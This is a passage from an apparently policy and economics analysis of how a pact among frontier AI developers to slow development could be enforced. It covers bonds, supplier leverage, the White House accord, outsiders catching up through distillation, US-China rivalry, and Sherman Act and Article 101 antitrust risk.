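| Loss of shared security information | The other developers | At once | The defector's models become easier to steal or misuse |
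| Refusal of cloud services or chips | Suppliers | Hours for cloud, months for chips | Suppliers lose sales, and Google supplies itself |
| Loss of insurance | Insurers | Usually at the next renewal | A rich company can do without |
| Loss of government contracts | Government agencies | Weeks or months | Agencies may want the defector's model most of all |
| Fines or a ban on training | Regulators and courts | Depends on the law | No US federal law sets a pace |

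Contract penalties may be hard to enforce. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, and the harm from breaking a restraint agreement is very hard to estimate. Courts would also refuse to enforce an agreement that broke antitrust law, a risk that Holland & Knight considers significant.

Firms that agree to fines may not accept them for long. In 1926, steelmakers from Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar agreed on production quotas and a fine of $4 for every ton above them. German producers kept exceeding their quota and paid most of the fines, then negotiated lower ones the next year. The other members needed Germany in the cartel more than they needed its money. AI developers could face the same problem if a leading company threatened to leave their agreement.

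Published findings put pressure on companies through people who can take their talent or money elsewhere. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few did so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Zvi suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The pressure may still be real, but Amodei is describing rewards for visible good practices. A recruit who wants to work on the best model might be attracted to a company that has secretly pulled ahead.

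Developers already share security information selectively. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a consortium that uses its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes how members exchange technical information and get access to a model that others can't use. A developer expelled from such a group would immediately lose these benefits. But if worse security then let criminals steal its model, everyone would suffer, so withholding commercial access would be safer than withholding warnings about vulnerabilities.

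State penalties could be the strongest, because a regulator can stop a company from training without losing profit itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicines. He would also leave companies liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations. Liability lets victims punish a careless developer, but only after the harm has occurred, and someone who merely fears a faster race has no grounds to sue.

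Existing penalties are tiny compared with large developers' revenue. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for not following its own published safety framework. A developer could therefore give an agreed limit some legal force by writing it into its framework. But Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the reasons.

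### How large a bond would have to be

A bond is money that a developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the agreement. Its advantage is that a defector can't keep the money by refusing to cooperate, even after winning a decisive lead. In the earlier example, a lone defector had a 10% chance of winning such a lead, which was worth 500. Defecting was worth 114.6, even though the rivals raced afterwards, compared with 100 for keeping the agreement.

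The bond, B, has to cancel the difference of 14.6. If the developer forfeits it one period after the breach, the condition is:

0.9 × B ≥ 14.6, so B ≥ 16.2

If the rivals forgive the breach and return to the agreement, only the bond deters defection. Defection is then worth 16 + 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 90, or 147, so the bond has to be at least 47 / 0.9, or 52.2.

| What rivals do after the breach | Smallest bond with no chance of a decisive lead | Smallest bond with a 10% chance |
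|---|---|---|
| Race for good | None | 16.2 |
| Return to the agreement | 6.7 | 52.2 |

A small bond can therefore replace racing as a punishment when no lead could be decisive. But if evaluators caught only half of all breaches, the bonds in the last row would have to double. The larger bond would then be 104, which is more than the agreement is worth to the developer.

For a company worth $1 trillion, a bond of 16.2% of its value would be $162 billion. Anthropic could just about pay this from its September cash and the money it raised in November, after setting aside what it has to pay within a year. OpenAI would probably find it harder because its losses are much larger. The deposit could earn interest, but neither company could spend it on computing.

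Developers could pledge newly issued shares instead of cash. The shares a defector forfeited would be worth far more if it won a decisive lead. If rivals raced after the breach, a pledge of 15% of the company would be enough, since 16 + 0.85 × 98.6 is slightly below 100. If they forgave it, the pledge would have to be about 36%. Existing shareholders would need to approve that risk, and some might sue if the company lost the shares over a disputed finding of a breach.

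The developers would also have to decide who gets a forfeited bond. If it went to the rivals, they would have a reason to make false accusations. A charity that funds safety research would be a better recipient. The holder should have to pay out the bond as soon as the evaluator confirms a breach. Otherwise, the rivals could agree to return the money in a later negotiation, just as the steelmakers reduced Germany's fines.

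### Investors and suppliers with something to lose

Owning part of a rival can make a firm less willing to harm it. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the November share sale, according to an amended filing described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares.

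Google and Amazon can't use these stakes to make Anthropic join or keep an agreement, because the stakes don't give either company control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. The co-founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors.

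Google's stake in Anthropic is 13.7%, about twice the earlier estimate of 7%. If Google alone raced, its own profit would rise from 10 to 16, while Anthropic's would fall from 10 to 2. Google would lose about 1.1 through its shares, much less than the 6 it would gain. The stake has a clearer effect in the repeated game. With its share of Anthropic's profit included, Google earns about 11.4 if both keep the agreement, 16.3 if it defects and 6.8 if both race. Its patience threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.52.

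*Partial Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2006) shows that among price-setting firms, one firm's stake in another makes collusion easier only if every firm in the industry owns part of at least one rival. A firm without such a stake is as tempted to cheat as before, so Anthropic's threshold remains 0.6 if it has no stake in Google. AI Central's claim that cross-holdings align the developers' incentives even without an agreement is therefore too strong.

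Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI, but that stake fell from 25% in June to 24% in September (Infobae, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre*, 2026). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, based on Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in three months, about 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September.

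Microsoft could hurt OpenAI quickly by cutting off its cloud services, but it would risk its own revenue and the value of its shares. OpenAI could also move some work elsewhere, since an April agreement lets it use other cloud providers. Because Microsoft sells OpenAI computing and takes a share of its revenue, it may not want OpenAI to slow down, and a supplier in this position is unlikely to volunteer to enforce a restraint agreement.

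Contracts could make the threat cheaper for cloud suppliers to carry out. Anthropic already has to pay Google and Amazon for cloud services whether or not it uses them. If the contracts also let the suppliers suspend training capacity after an evaluator found a violation and still collect their fees, they would have much less reason to ignore violations. However, Google might gain from stopping a competitor even when the evidence was poor, so the evaluator would have to make the decision.

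No cloud company has similar power over Google, which supplies its own computing. Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to most of the other developers, but the chips they already have would keep working. An agreement that relied on suppliers for enforcement would therefore constrain Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google, and the two might reasonably refuse it unless Google posted a larger bond.

### The White House accord

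The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how far the companies have got in practice. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. It is one page long. Each company promises four things:

- controls that monitor its models during training and deployment and stop them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways
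- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

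None of the four promises limits how fast a company may build more capable models. A company that broke them would save some money and avoid awkward questions, but it would gain far less than a developer that secretly raced. Compliance with the accord would therefore be only weak evidence that the same companies would keep a restraint agreement.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. It also has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If an auditor finds a fault, the company's own board has to respond. Nvidia's signature brings in the main chip supplier, but Nvidia hasn't agreed under the accord to withhold chips from anyone.

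Companies also face some legal pressure from outside the accord. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that falsely claimed to comply might face legal risk. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The force will also consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts.

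The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
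| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to see who is late, but a late company still faces no stated penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators by December, so hiring an auditor is probably a bigger change for the other four.

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In Levenstein and Suslow's sample, cartels with a trade association were far less likely to break up than similar cartels without one. The Forum could eventually keep a record of breaches or arrange for a bank to hold bonds. So far its agreed task is coordination, and the companies have given it no power to punish a member.

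## Firms outside the agreement and new entrants

Bonds, contract penalties and evaluators' findings can deter only companies that have joined an agreement. The members' restraint also gives outsiders a chance to catch up. The likely outsiders are developers in China, smaller firms that build on openly released models, and American rivals that decline to take part, such as Meta.

### How outsiders wear down a cartel

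OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, lost much of its power to outsiders in the 1980s. It limited output to keep prices high, and the high prices made drilling worthwhile in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. As production there grew, Saudi Arabia defended the price by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 4 million in 1985. It then gave up defending the price, which fell by more than half within months.

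Suppose, with invented numbers, that three cartel members each produce at a cost of 20 per unit, and that the price is 100 minus the total output of all firms. The members choose the joint output that maximizes their combined profit, taking the outsiders' output as given. Without the agreement, they also compete with one another.

| Outsiders' output | Members' output under the agreement | Price | Members' joint profit under the agreement | Members' joint profit without it | Gain from the agreement |
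|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 900 | 675 | 225 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 75 | 25 |

Once outsiders produce 40 units, the members have halved their output and lost three quarters of their gain. If lawyers and monitoring cost them 150 per period, the agreement would be worth keeping in the second row but not in the third.

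As long as the outsiders' output stays the same, the members are no more tempted to cheat one another in the third row than in the first, because all the profits in the patience test shrink by the same proportion. The threshold for three firms therefore remains 0.57. But if the outsiders keep growing, each member expects to earn less every year, so the firms need more patience to keep the agreement, as they would in a declining market.

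A producer outside an oil cartel lowers the price as soon as it sells more oil. An AI firm outside a restraint agreement can also take customers immediately, especially if it charges less, but if it is well behind, it adds little to the danger at the frontier until it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, the risk of disaster depends on the more capable developer. The agreement's members therefore have some time before outsiders undo its safety benefit, depending on the size of their lead.

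### Why Meta declined

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. In *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, Mathur (2026) reports his argument that each developer already has reason to slow down when safety requires it, because users won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable if their systems cause harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking anyone else to wait.

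If Zuckerberg is right, the developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma and don't need an agreement. His argument works well for failures that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files, but it is weaker for a disaster that mostly hurts people who never bought the product. Liability covers some of that harm, but a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $3 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a third of their losses.

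Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed to using most of its computing for products that serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other developers could do the same. This is a kind of unilateral limit, but a company could keep it while using 49% of its computing to pursue recursive self-improvement. Rivals would also find it as hard to check as the share of computing a company uses for safety.

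Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places Zuckerberg closer to Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time and has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, cites Zuckerberg's refusal and the competitiveness of technology executives as reasons to doubt that the companies will ever form a cartel.

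Zuckerberg refused to coordinate but did not rule out slowing down, and the Muse delay suggests that Meta will sometimes do so. The other developers couldn't plan around Meta's pauses, because Meta would decide when they began and ended. Meta also has the data centres to catch up, and US export controls don't restrict it. A law covering every American developer would solve this problem more reliably than an agreement Meta could ignore.

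### What a newcomer would need

Building a frontier model from scratch is too expensive for almost everyone. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A single run is also a small part of what a developer spends, as Anthropic's $895 billion of computing commitments suggest.

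Skilled researchers are expensive too. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of the models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail. But researchers can change employers, and California, where most of the leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete clauses. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and a restraint agreement might prompt impatient researchers to leave for a company that was still developing AI at full speed.

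For China, the main barrier is chips. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that AI leadership depends on energy, talent and computing power, and that China meaningfully lags only in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's total could still be growing. If Nvidia's tripled, for example, Huawei's would have to rise by half to reach 2%. The comparison leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad.

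The US government has been closing some of these routes. On 16 November, it tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. The most advanced chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

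Bessent added that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If so, China is accepting slower progress now to gain independence later, and American controls will matter less once its own chips improve. The United States may also loosen those controls, as President Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they will no longer be the most advanced.

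Catching up also takes less computing as time passes. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer that reaches a level one year after the leader would need about 35% as much computing as the leader did. A slowdown at the frontier would give outsiders longer to benefit from these efficiency gains before the leaders advanced again.

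Firms that start from an open model, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, avoid most of the initial cost. They can adapt the model to a particular task fairly cheaply, but they would need far more computing to make it more capable than the frontier models. They are therefore more likely to misuse existing capabilities or undercut the members on price than to overtake them. The companies that train the open models, many of them Chinese, pose a greater threat.

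### Copying the leader's answers

Outsiders can also learn directly from the leader through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The copy costs much less than the original because the leader has already done much of the development.

In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

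OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect copying of their models that breaks their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The three companies most likely to form a restraint agreement have therefore begun to cooperate on holding back outsiders, though critics may see this as incumbents protecting themselves.

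Slowing releases would give copiers less to work with. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that coordination among US laboratories alone might slow the frontier and preserve their lead, if foreign developers depend heavily on what publicly released American models can do. mtslive calls this speculation and notes that slower releases don't necessarily mean much slower progress inside the companies.

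Limiting only releases would be a problem for safety, because members could keep racing internally. If they slowed training but released each model as soon as it was ready, outsiders could copy everything they had. Members that wanted both safety and a lead over outsiders would have to slow training and delay some releases.

### How soon outsiders could catch up

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been about four months behind the best models overall since January 2026. Amodei gave a later figure for Chinese models in his November essay, writing that US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is an upper limit on the usual lead, so it doesn't conflict with Epoch's estimate. Epoch's figure covers only models that outsiders can test, so the leaders' unreleased models may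 be further ahead.

The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a four-month lag is 5 points. If the members of an agreement halve their pace to 7.5 points a year while outsiders continue at 15, the gap shrinks by 7.5 points a year and closes in eight months. If outsiders instead slow to 10 because they rely partly on copying the leaders, the gap shrinks by 2.5 points a year and closes in two years.

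| Outsiders' lag at the start | Gap in points | Time to catch up at 15 points a year | Time to catch up at 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | 8 months | 2 years |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 12 months | 15 | 2 years | 6 years |

A milder limit would last longer. If members cut their pace by a quarter instead of a half, outsiders at full speed would need 16 months to close a four-month gap. If outsiders gained only 10 points a year, members could slow to the same pace, a cut of one third, and keep their whole lead.

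Outsiders also limit how much time an agreement can add for safety research. Suppose developers are worried about a capability level 30 points above today's best models, which they would reach in two years by racing at 15 points a year. Outsiders that start 5 points behind and keep racing at that pace will reach it in two years and four months, however slowly the members go. The agreement then gains only four months, which is the outsiders' initial lag. If the outsiders slow to 10 points a year, they take three and a half years, and the agreement gains 18 months.

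In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before models reached critical levels of capability. An agreement among American companies could gain that much time only if outsiders also slowed down or started much more than four months behind.

The evidence weakly favours the slower assumption for developers in China and others that copy. They have less access to the best chips, and statements from both governments suggest that distillation is common. But much of the evidence comes from American companies and agencies that want tighter controls. Chinese developers have also stayed close to the frontier despite the chip shortage. This may mean they depend on copying, or have become very good at using limited computing power, in which case they would slow down less. mtslive proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the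 public capabilities of American models, which would help settle the question.

The full-speed assumption is safer for Meta, which has its own computing and research staff. There is no evidence that its progress depends as much on copying.

A developer that only copied the members' models would never catch up. If it could reproduce each new model four months after release, it would stay four months behind whether the members gained 15 points a year on an index or 7.5. The slower pace would shrink its gap from 5 points to 2.5, so someone looking only at the index might conclude that the agreement was failing, even though the lead in time hadn't changed. Members should therefore track how long outsiders take to match each release as well as the difference in scores.

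Members could also agree in advance to speed up if an outsider came too close. With a limit of 2 points, outsiders at full speed would trigger such a clause after about five months. This would reassure members who feared losing their lead, but it would let an outsider end the slowdown, perhaps with a model that did well on the index but worse in practice. An evaluator would need to test the outsider's model on tasks its developer hadn't seen.

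### Whether restraint would hand China the lead

Those who fear that a slowdown would help China can point to the eight months in the table. Trump responded to the pacing proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Bessent calls an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead in AI may also have military value. If so, a government would treat losing it as much more serious than a company losing market share.

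Amodei shares much of this fear. He wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and in November he rejected a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he thinks the United States can safely slow down if it restricts China's access to chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres.

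Others think the lead over China is already large enough. Alberto argues that China is too far behind for pacing to threaten Western dominance. Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and especially doubts that China would push the frontier forward much after catching up. If he is right about that, the table overstates the danger, because a developer that is good at following might slow down once it had nobody to follow.

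Both sides can accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about how fast China would advance without American chips and models to learn from. If Anthropic's progress stopped completely during its six-week delay while Chinese developers continued, the delay would use up a quarter of a six-month lead or an eighth of a 12-month lead. The United States could absorb one such delay, but a year at half pace would shorten its lead by six months against a rival that continued at full speed.

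The controls that protect the lead may weaken if the United States relies on them for long. In an essay on AI leadership, Anthropic describes two possible outcomes for 2028. Democracies secure a commanding lead if the United States tightens its controls on chips and copying, and China competes close to the frontier if the United States fails to do so. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese rivals, but the two outcomes illustrate a weakness in its pacing plan, because a slowdown that is safe only under strict controls becomes dangerous if a later government relaxes them.

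### China's response and the talks with the United States

China's government did not welcome the pacing proposal. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Both objected mainly to the chip controls that accompanied the proposal, so their criticism doesn't show that China would reject every limit on AI.

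The two parts of Amodei's plan conflict. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing. China would have little reason to accept a slowdown that preserved an American lead. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, an equal cut left the follower worse off than racing unless the leader compensated it, and chip controls would add to the follower's loss. Easier access to chips might compensate China, but it would remove the protection that makes a slowdown seem acceptable to Amodei.

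The two governments have agreed on less contentious matters. In September, they set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

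Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes no such agreement, but reports that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't explain what they would require, so its account deserves less weight.

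None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump also told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The chip rule announced three days earlier remains in dispute, and China has threatened countermeasures.

The incident channel could still help a later agreement. If a Chinese developer had an accident like the Hugging Face attack and its government reported it, American developers would learn that their rivals faced the same danger. They might then be more confident that China wanted to slow down too. But a speed limit would require each side to check how fast the other's companies are advancing, and a government can report an accident without revealing that. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit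 in Miami, where they also have to decide the future of their tariff truce.

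## What antitrust law allows and how it affects stability

Two governments can agree to limit AI without breaking antitrust law, but American developers might break it by agreeing to the same limits among themselves. This legal risk matters even if no court ever rules against the developers, because the monitoring and penalties that help an agreement last also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

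### Output limits under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts mostly use one of two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement because of its type, without examining its effects or the reasons for it. This rule covers price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and limiting output. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, the court weighs the agreement's harms and benefits to competition. A plaintiff in a per se case mainly has to prove that the agreement existed. Rule-of-reason cases take far more evidence, and defendants usually win them.

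A restraint agreement closely resembles a limit on output. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety reason, however compelling, would save an agreement that a court saw as purely a limit on output. It expects a court to view developers more favorably if they invest jointly in safety research but each set their own timetable.

Per se treatment is a serious risk but not a certainty. Developers could argue that they were limiting research, not output, since they could still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts also sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. The Justice Department's 1969 case against American carmakers over smog controls also concerned research, but it ended in a settlement, so there is no ruling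 to follow.

### Whether safety counts as a defence

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs that endangered the public.

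The Court rejected the society's defence, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that even under the rule of reason, judges may ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public.

AI developers would similarly have to argue that competing on speed makes their products dangerous. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to them because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no dealings with the companies. That distinction is weaker than it seems, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who had no dealings with its engineers. The possible scale of the harm is a better reason to treat AI differently, but the 1978 ruling makes no exception for very large dangers.

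Developers have a better argument under the doctrine of ancillary restraints. Courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers had planned neighbouring stores and agreed on which goods each would not sell. A federal appeals court applied the rule of reason because the retailers might not have built the stores together without that promise.

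Suppose three developers set up a joint testing programme and agree not to release a new model until it has passed the shared tests. The delay supports the testing, and customers get better information about what they are buying. If the developers instead agreed to halve the speed of their research, the slowdown would be the agreement's whole purpose and would support no joint product. The ancillary-restraints argument is therefore stronger for limits on release than for limits on training, although limits on release may protect the least.

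Even the rule of reason might not let developers count safety in their favour. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an unnamed antitrust expert warns that the 1978 ruling may stop courts and agencies from weighing other benefits against lost competition, and that agencies lack the expertise to do so. Developers would be safer arguing that joint testing improves competition than that safety matters more than competition.

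### What European law adds

An American agreement could also break European law, because all the leading developers sell in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". It therefore covers a pact to slow research more explicitly than the Sherman Act does. The European Commission applied Article 101 to the German carmakers' agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust.

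Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission's acting head of competition has stressed that, in cases involving pricing algorithms, proof of a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough to establish an infringement. Developers that privately exchanged training schedules could face the same kind of case.

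Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 contains an explicit exemption. An agreement has to meet all four of its conditions.

| Condition | How a restraint agreement might fare |
|---|---|
| It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress | Safer AI might count as progress, but the agreement would slow progress in capability |
| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Customers would be safer along with everyone else, but nobody can say by how much |
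| The restrictions are indispensable | Developers would have to show that separate pauses or joint testing would not be enough |
| The firms cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products | This gets harder to meet as more of the leading developers join |

The last condition conflicts with stability. A restraint agreement needs at least Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and would be more stable if Meta joined. But each firm that joins leaves less competition outside the agreement, so the members would have to argue that they still competed with each other on price, features and service.

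In 1999, the European Commission set an encouraging precedent by exempting an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models, although the makers supplied almost the whole European market. It counted cleaner air as a benefit and estimated that society gained more than seven times what buyers paid in higher prices. But engineers can calculate how much electricity a more efficient washing machine saves, whereas estimates of how much a slowdown would reduce the chance of an AI disaster are mostly guesswork.

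Companies can no longer routinely ask the Commission to approve an agreement in advance. They have to judge for themselves whether it meets the conditions, and risk a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

### How legal risk rises with commitment

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one model's failed safety test can stop work at several companies. The scheme has four versions, and Felstead's 2025 paper assesses the legal risk of each under American law. The last column of the table covers what would keep developers from defecting.

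| Version | How a pause begins | Antitrust risk | What deters defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | Damage to reputation |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to stop | Substantial, with some case for the rule of reason | The auditor's findings and any penalty in its contracts |
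| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to commission tests, share failures and stop | High, with a risk of per se treatment | The promises themselves and any agreed penalties |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulator requires it | None for obeying the law | Penalties from the state |

In the mutual-auditor version, no developer signs a contract with a rival. But each knows the others have made the same promise, and one developer's failed test still stops another's work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests, with no room for discretion, would give the developers a reasonable argument for the rule of reason. He also suggests exploring whether the auditor could qualify as a standards body, which would give it some legal protection. The current statute protects the standards body but not the companies that take part in it.

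A promise that looks unilateral can also become an agreement if keeping it requires a rival's cooperation. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own. But *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) argues that the other project would presumably have to consent to the help, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

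Conditional promises are legally risky even if nobody accepts them. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis had told investors on a call that it would end a price war if its only major rival cooperated. The commission claimed only that Valassis had invited an agreement, not that the two companies had reached one.

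A restraint agreement's stability depends on each developer holding back only as long as the others do, and that condition increases the antitrust risk. A developer that promises to hold back regardless of what its rivals do takes much less legal risk, but it gives them no reason to hold back too.

Everything else that strengthens the agreement can also become evidence. A written limit provides the terms, and an evaluator's reports to rivals show that the companies were monitoring one another. A notice that starts a pause shows that one developer controlled another's output. A forfeited bond shows that the developer had made a commitment. Felstead calls this the real quagmire, because the features that might make a pause work also establish the agreement a court could condemn.

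Developers could avoid part of the problem if each separately published a limit and let an evaluator report publicly on whether it complied, so that rivals could watch and respond. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that parallel behaviour alone does not break Section 1, even when firms consider how their rivals are likely to act. But developers that could not discuss terms would probably settle for a weaker limit, like the petrol stations that managed only a slightly higher price without speaking. They would also face a greater legal risk in Europe, where signals between rivals can amount to a concerted practice.

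### How illegality weakens an agreement

American courts would not enforce an illegal restraint agreement, and Article 101 makes such agreements void. A defector could therefore refuse to pay an agreed penalty, and might also sue the bank holding its bond to recover the money. The members would have to rely on penalties that don't require a court, such as racing or withholding commercial access to a model.

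Members may also owe damages to customers. American plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their loss, and each defendant is liable for the whole amount. Suppose four developers cause a loss of 100 and together owe 300. If three settle for 20 each, the fourth can owe the remaining 240. It can't make the other three share the bill, so each company wants to settle before the others. Plaintiffs often give the first company to settle better terms in return for evidence against the rest.

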